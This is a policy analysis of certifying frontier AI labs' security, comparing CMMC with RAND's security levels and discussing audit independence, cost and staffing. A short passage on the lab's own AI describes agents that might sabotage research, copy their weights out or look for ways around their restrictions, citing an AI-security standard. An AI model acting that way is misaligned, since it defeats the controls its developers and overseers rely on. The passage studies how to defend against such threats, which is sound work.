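Congress has told DoD to extend CMMC to the artificial intelligence (AI) it buys, and researchers have proposed outside audits of frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced AI. CMMC is a useful precedent, but labs differ from defense contractors. There may be only about ten labs, which makes it easier to check each one thoroughly but harder to find an assessor willing to risk losing one as a client. Labs also attract attackers so capable that CMMC Level 2 probably wouldn't keep them out.

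### The AI provision in the 2026 defense act

Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, requires DoD to write a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI systems it acquires. DoD must then make contractors follow the framework by amending DFARS or taking similar action. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), a page in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, gives the full text.

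The duties apply to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts such a system under an agreement with DoD. They cover the system's source code, training data, development methods and weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the lab's safeguards. A model that a lab keeps for its own research and never supplies to DoD appears to fall outside the section, even if it is the lab's most capable one.

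Section 1513 requires DoD to build the framework as an extension of its existing cybersecurity frameworks, including CMMC, "to the maximum extent feasible". The strictest requirements must give protection similar to that of national security systems, which include the government's classified networks. That is well above CMMC, whose three levels all deal with unclassified information. The section also requires DoD to weigh better security against slower AI development. It does not specify who should check compliance, so DoD could choose self-assessment, C3PAOs, DIBCAC or something else.

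Congress set no deadline for the framework, as Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* notes, but required a status update by June 16, 2026. It is not publicly clear whether DoD delivered one. Four weeks after that date, DoD suspended the outside checks in CMMC, the program it was supposed to extend. As of early December, it does not appear to have published an AI framework. CMMC took almost six years to go from an act of Congress to contracts. At that pace, AI security requirements would reach contracts in late 2031.

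Section 1512 of the same act requires a security policy for the AI that DoD uses (Congressional Research Service, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*). A review of DoD's current practices was due on August 31, 2026 (Washington Examiner, *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*). A separate framework for assessing AI models, due in June 2027, must include security requirements (WilmerHale, *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity*, 2025).

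In August 2026, lawmakers criticized the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc" while the White House worked with AI companies on secret safety measures (Tucker 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). In October, Vincent (2026) reported in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that the bill would create new reporting requirements for large AI contractors, but its guidance would be voluntary.

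### What outsiders check now

According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), some leading labs had hired conventional security auditors as of December 2025, for example to produce a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's security controls. This kind of auditing is mature and common among technology companies. Outside checks on the protection of model weights were then far less developed.

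Most other outside assessments test what a model can do, such as whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. These assessments are voluntary, and each lab negotiates its own terms. In one of the deeper reviews, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, including some unpublished material. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of a lab's safety and security culture.

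By January 2026, laws had added little outside checking of security. Brundage and colleagues report that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all cover information security. But they found few substantive standards in existing regulations, which generally required companies only to have a safety and security policy. Companies that sign the EU code also agree to independent evaluations if they can find qualified assessors, but signing is voluntary, and Meta had not signed. An evaluation of a model's risks also does not have to test whether a spy could copy its weights.

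The major labs have published their own security policies. Without an outside check, these policies resemble the promises defense contractors made before CMMC. Labs do not necessarily exaggerate as some contractors did, but outsiders have the same difficulty telling whether they do.

### CMMC beside RAND's five security levels

RAND, a nonprofit research organization, produced the best-known scale for judging a lab's defenses (RAND, 2024). It interviewed 32 experts about how attackers might steal model weights, and defined five security levels by the kinds of attackers each should stop. RAND did not compare its first two levels with CMMC, so those entries in the third column are our own judgment.

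| RAND level | Attackers it should stop | Closest part of CMMC | Examples of what RAND adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Much of Level 2 | Encrypted weights |
| 2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Much of Level 2 | Weights kept only on servers, never on laptops |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | The 110 requirements and Level 3 | No direct access to the weights, even for authorized staff |
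| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | None | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | None | Weights on a completely isolated network |

A lab with a CMMC Level 3 certificate would have met only part of RAND's third level. That level adds about 40 items to everything in the first two levels, and RAND lists the measures in NIST SP 800-171 and those of CMMC Level 3 as two of them.

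RAND seems to expect less of CMMC Level 3 than DoD does. DoD aims Level 3 at advanced persistent threats, a category that includes foreign intelligence services. RAND lists the same requirements among defenses against criminals and insiders, one level below its first defenses against state hackers. RAND wrote before DoD issued the final CMMC rule, and model weights need different protection from documents, so this does not prove that Level 3 fails to protect documents from advanced persistent threats. But a lab should not treat a Level 3 certificate as evidence that it could resist a determined state.

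AI labs cannot yet reach the fifth level. RAND judged in 2024 that none could, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, have drafted a standard that would let labs reach it by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. An assessor could honestly certify that a lab had taken certain steps toward this level, but not that it was safe from such an attack.

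**Insiders.** CMMC restricts insiders, for example by requiring companies to screen people before giving them access to CUI. But the machine shop's engineer can usually copy any drawing he or she has permission to open. At RAND's third level, even trusted researchers must work with the weights through approved software that makes them hard to copy.

Labs also have a defense that the machine shop lacks, because weights are very large files. Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes, and hardware lets only ten kilobytes a second out of the room where they are stored. Stealing them over that connection would take:

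2,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 10,000 bytes per second = 200,000,000 seconds, or more than six years

Under a limit on how fast data can leave the network, a five-megabyte drawing would get out in about eight minutes. The limit is harder to apply to a model with millions of customers, because the model's answers also have to get out. Some of RAND's experts thought such a limit extremely useful, while others thought it ineffective and damaging to legitimate work.

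The limit does little to protect a lab's research ideas. A later RAND report points out that these ideas are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, so they are much harder to contain than weights. In this respect they are more like the missile-fin drawing.

**The lab's own AI.** Labs also use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. An agent that writes code or runs experiments may have as much access as an engineer. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the lab as a distinct kind of insider threat. They expect defenses against state attackers to help, but their first draft has no measures designed specifically for it.

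CMMC was not written with AI agents in mind. An assessor could check which files an agent may open, as with any other software. But background checks and security training work only on people, and none of the 110 requirements calls for checking whether a program might look for ways around its restrictions. A version of CMMC for AI labs would need new requirements for agents, and the research needed to write them is still at an early stage.

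### Can a checklist judge a lab?

A fixed checklist works for the basics. An assessor can check whether a lab encrypts its weights, installs updates on time and logs visitors to its data center. RAND's experts largely agreed on what belongs in the first two levels.

They agreed much less about the top two levels. Some thought the third level's measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Assessors are unlikely to reach consistent results against requirements that experts dispute. Assessments may differ even where the wording is settled, as they did with CMMC when the Inspector General's auditors and DIBCAC disagreed about something as ordinary as idle accounts.

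A lab's systems can also meet the wording of a requirement while defeating its purpose. Suppose a checklist forbids any program that copies the weights. A program that reads out one weight at a time might pass, but an engineer could run it repeatedly until it had produced them all. RAND uses this example to explain why a program must be hard to abuse, a stricter test than whether it copies anything. To apply that test, an assessor has to understand the code and work out how a thief could misuse it.

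CMMC's problems with scope would probably be worse at a lab. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can be right about the system it examined but wrong about the company as a whole. A lab may protect its best-known product well while leaving a more capable research model on a less secure network. RAND makes a similar point about spare copies of a model, since a thief needs only one that is badly protected. CMMC's scope problems suggest that assessors should search for the copies themselves instead of starting from the lab's own list.

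CMMC's points system would also work badly for AI labs. RAND stresses that extra investment against one kind of attack does not make up for weak defenses against another. A lab with excellent encryption and an administrator who can be bribed has a serious weakness, however high its total score. CMMC partly addresses this by making its most important requirements compulsory. A lab standard could go further and report each area separately, with no total.

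A three-year certificate would last too long, because labs change their systems constantly. Brundage and colleagues propose basing how often something is checked on how quickly it changes. An auditor might review the lab's management once or twice a year, look again after a major release or incident, and monitor fast-changing settings automatically. Each certificate would state the conditions it depends on and would lapse if they changed. This resembles the Cyber AB's idea of assessing only what is new since the last visit.

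Certification for AI labs should probably start with a checklist, followed by an authorized attack. The checklist would hold every lab to the same minimum and let outsiders compare results. A skilled team would then try to reach the model weights by any route the lab had agreed to in advance. Even if the team failed, the attempt would be better evidence of the lab's security than more paperwork. RAND's third security level already calls for an elite outside team with substantial funding and access to the lab's designs and code.

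### A few rich clients

Most C3PAOs can afford to lose a customer. A C3PAO that issues two certificates a month gets about 4 percent of its yearly assessment income from each. An auditor of AI labs would find it much harder to afford losing a customer, because there are so few labs.

Brundage and colleagues note that other fields often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10 or 15 percent of the firm's fees. If ten labs each paid the same fee, an audit firm with no other work would need at least seven of them as clients to keep each one below 15 percent. At most one firm could do that, and it would have a near-monopoly. Firms could instead earn most of their money from other work. A firm paid $1 million by one lab would need total fees of about $6.7 million to keep that lab below 15 percent.

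Auditors depend on labs for access as well as money. They need a lab's permission to see its systems, and an auditor that publishes harsh findings may not get it again. Many of the experts who understand these systems own shares in a lab or used to work for one. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the lab they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. They would also impose waiting periods on people who move between labs and auditors, but accept that exceptions might be needed because there are few experts.

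The government also has a conflict of interest. DoD can usually replace a machine shop that fails its assessment, but if an AI lab fails, DoD may lose a system that its staff rely on and that only two or three other companies could replace, so officials might prefer a lenient result. This is an inference, but CMMC offers some support for it, since DoD suspended outside certification when it feared losing suppliers.

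In the Gujarat experiment, random assignment, payment from a common pool and rechecks together made pollution auditors more honest. Rechecks would be easier for AI labs than for defense contractors because there are so few labs. DIBCAC has few assessors to spare for rechecking CMMC certificates, but a second team could recheck part of every lab audit. Random assignment would help less, because there might be only two or three qualified firms without ties to a particular lab.

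Brundage and colleagues list insurers, regulators and an industry-wide levy as possible sources of payment for audits. Insurers have a financial incentive to want thorough audits because they lose money if an audit misses a serious weakness. Because the evidence on these alternatives is thin, Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any of them yet, but they call for progress on the question by the end of 2026.

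### Ten labs, eight assessors, six weeks

Suppose a team of eight spends six weeks at each of ten labs every year. The work adds up to:

10 labs × 8 people × 6 weeks = 480 person-weeks

If each person spends 24 weeks a year on assessments and the rest on reports, training and studying new attacks, one team can cover four labs. Three teams, or 24 people, would be enough. That is about 2 percent of the 1,100 certified CMMC assessors in August 2026.

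Each assessment would still be far more thorough than a C3PAO's. Eight people working 40 hours a week for six weeks would work 1,920 hours, 16 times the 120 hours DoD assumed for a small contractor. One lab's assessment would cost about $500,000 at the roughly $260 an hour DoD used in its estimates, though rare specialists would surely charge more.

Finding the right 24 people would be much harder than finding 24 people. Each team might need:

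- A lead assessor
- Two specialists in attacking networks as a foreign intelligence service would
- An expert in the chips and servers that run AI models
- An engineer who has trained large models and knows where copies of the weights end up
- An expert in insider threats
- An expert in the physical security of data centers
- A specialist in controlling AI agents

Three teams would need three chip experts. Suppose 60 people in the country have the right skills, and a third of them hold a security clearance. That leaves 20. If half of those are ruled out because they own shares in a lab or have recently worked for one, ten remain. If one in ten of those would leave their current job, there is one candidate for three posts. These numbers are invented, but they show how a shortage can arise even when only a few assessors are needed.

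Clearances matter most at RAND's upper levels, where assessors may need secret information about how foreign agencies break in, and not every assessment would need them. The background investigations for CMMC assessors take several months and do not give them a clearance. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting could ever be good enough at the fifth level, or whether labs would need the government's help.

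A shared deadline could make the shortage worse. If all ten labs had to be certified by the same date and waited until the last 12 weeks, each team could assess only two, so the program would need five teams and five chip experts. CMMC's single start date for Phase II raised the same worry, so a lab program should give each lab its own deadline.

Assessment teams could also share specialists. If each team needs a chip expert for only two of the six weeks, one expert could visit all ten labs in 20 weeks. That would solve the staffing problem, but the expert would then know the weaknesses of every leading lab, which would give a foreign intelligence service good reason to recruit them.

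### Proposals for auditing labs, and the objections

Brundage and colleagues set out the fullest proposal for private audits, which would cover security along with other risks, such as misuse of a lab's models. A public body would accredit the private auditors, inspect their audits and withdraw accreditation from those who did poor work. This body would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal to oversee the auditors of listed companies.

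They also define four levels of assurance, which describe how much an audit can establish.

| Assurance level | How auditors work | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks or months on one system, relying heavily on the lab's statements | Undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Months of work, repeating some of the lab's own tests and interviewing staff | Problems outside the sample and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
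| 3 | Years of access to all systems, with continuous monitoring | Deception that reaches the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Constant verification with tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend their first level for all frontier AI and their second as a near-term goal for the most advanced labs. They considered the third very difficult and the fourth infeasible at the start of 2026. A CMMC certification probably falls between the first two. The C3PAO tests controls directly, but it has only a few days and usually starts from the contractor's own account of its network.

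An attacker could use an auditor's files as a guide to breaking into the lab. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could work on the lab's premises or on monitored devices, and that different auditors could see different parts of the lab. CMMC is a useful precedent because the contractor keeps the evidence, and DoD receives only codes that reveal whether the evidence was later changed. More advanced tools would let auditors run tests without seeing a model's weights, but developers had tried these tools only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

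Secrecy also limits what the public learns. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the lab's board the full report and publishing a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. Outsiders would have to trust the auditor about the rest, so the auditor's independence would matter even more than it does in CMMC.

The price of an audit is a weaker objection for AI labs than for machine shops. RAND cites a report that training GPT-4, a model from 2023, cost $78 million. A $1 million audit is about 1 percent of that, and later models may have cost much more. Delay may be a bigger problem than price, if engineers have to stop work to answer auditors or a release has to wait for a result. Price would also matter more to a small company near the frontier, and Brundage and colleagues accept that some startups might give up on a product because of it.

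**False assurance** is the most serious of the three objections. People may take a certificate to mean that a lab is safe when the auditor has confirmed something much narrower. Financial auditing has long had this problem, since the public tends to think an audit rules out fraud. A lab could also use an easy audit to fend off stricter regulation.

Buyers would be less likely to overestimate a lab's security if its certificate stated which attackers the lab should be able to stop, which systems the auditors examined, and how far they relied on the lab's own claims. CMMC Level 2 does not name an attacker, so a buyer might reasonably think it offers more protection than it does. Clearer certificates would not solve the whole problem, because few people read them. If the best available audit cannot show that a lab would withstand an attack by a state, that should be in the first line of the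 summary.

### Private assessors, a government team or a mix

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven US security programs in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They compare four approaches for AI labs:

- **Mandatory government standards** would give the most security and cover every high-risk developer, but would burden the industry most.
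- **Authorization for federal use** would cover only companies that want government business.
- **Industry certification** would be more flexible, but probably weaker, because companies could decline to join.
- **Self-regulation with government help** would burden companies least and improve security only in places.

CMMC and section 1513 are both closest to the second approach. Both work through contracts, so neither reaches a company that sells nothing to DoD. Brundage and colleagues mention Safe Superintelligence, a lab that does not prioritize selling to businesses or releasing products at all. A contract rule would not cover a lab like that, even if it built the world's most capable model.

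The choice of assessor is a separate question. The table compares three designs, using inferences from CMMC and the Gujarat experiment.

| Design | Quality | Conflicts of interest | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private assessors that labs choose and pay | Can offer high salaries, but may compete by being lenient | Severe, because each client matters so much | Can grow quickly, but few have clearances |
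| A government team like DIBCAC | Can use secret information about attackers | No fees from labs, but the government may depend on their products | Enough for ten labs if it can hire specialists |
| A mix with pooled payment, assigned assessors and rechecks | Combines private and government skills | Weakest link between a result and future income | Needs the most coordination |

The main argument for private assessors in CMMC, that DIBCAC could never visit 76,000 companies, does not apply to ten labs. A team of 24 would be smaller than the 46-person staff that DIBCAC was recruiting in 2019, and the UK's AI Security Institute already has more than 100 technical staff.

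Brundage and colleagues still prefer mostly private auditors. They argue that governments struggle to hire and keep AI experts, that governments adapt slowly to new technology, and that one institution should not hold too much power over AI. The hiring argument is strong because a lab can pay an engineer several times a government salary. Labs may also hesitate to show their most valuable secrets to a government with its own intelligence agencies, especially a foreign government.

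On this evidence, a mixed design looks best for the most advanced labs. It could work as follows:

1. Each lab pays into a common fund. At $1 million an audit, $12 million a year would cover ten audits and two complete repeats.
2. A public body assigns each lab an accredited audit firm that has no recent ties to it.
3. Government specialists with clearances join the team to test defenses against state attackers.
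4. A different team repeats part of each audit, without seeing the first team's results.
5. The public body publishes a short summary and compares the two teams' findings to judge the auditors.

DIBCAC's joint assessments with C3PAOs show that private and government assessors can work together. The public body should also be ready before the first certificates are issued. In CMMC, the Cyber AB had not yet met the international standard that applies to it when C3PAOs began certifying contractors.

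A practical weakness of the mixed design is that someone has to make the labs pay and let assessors in. DoD could require this in its contracts, but labs that don't want its business would have to volunteer unless Congress passed a law. Labs might volunteer if their main rivals did too. But with only ten labs, one refusal would leave a tenth of the industry unchecked, and a thief needs to find only one lab with poor security.
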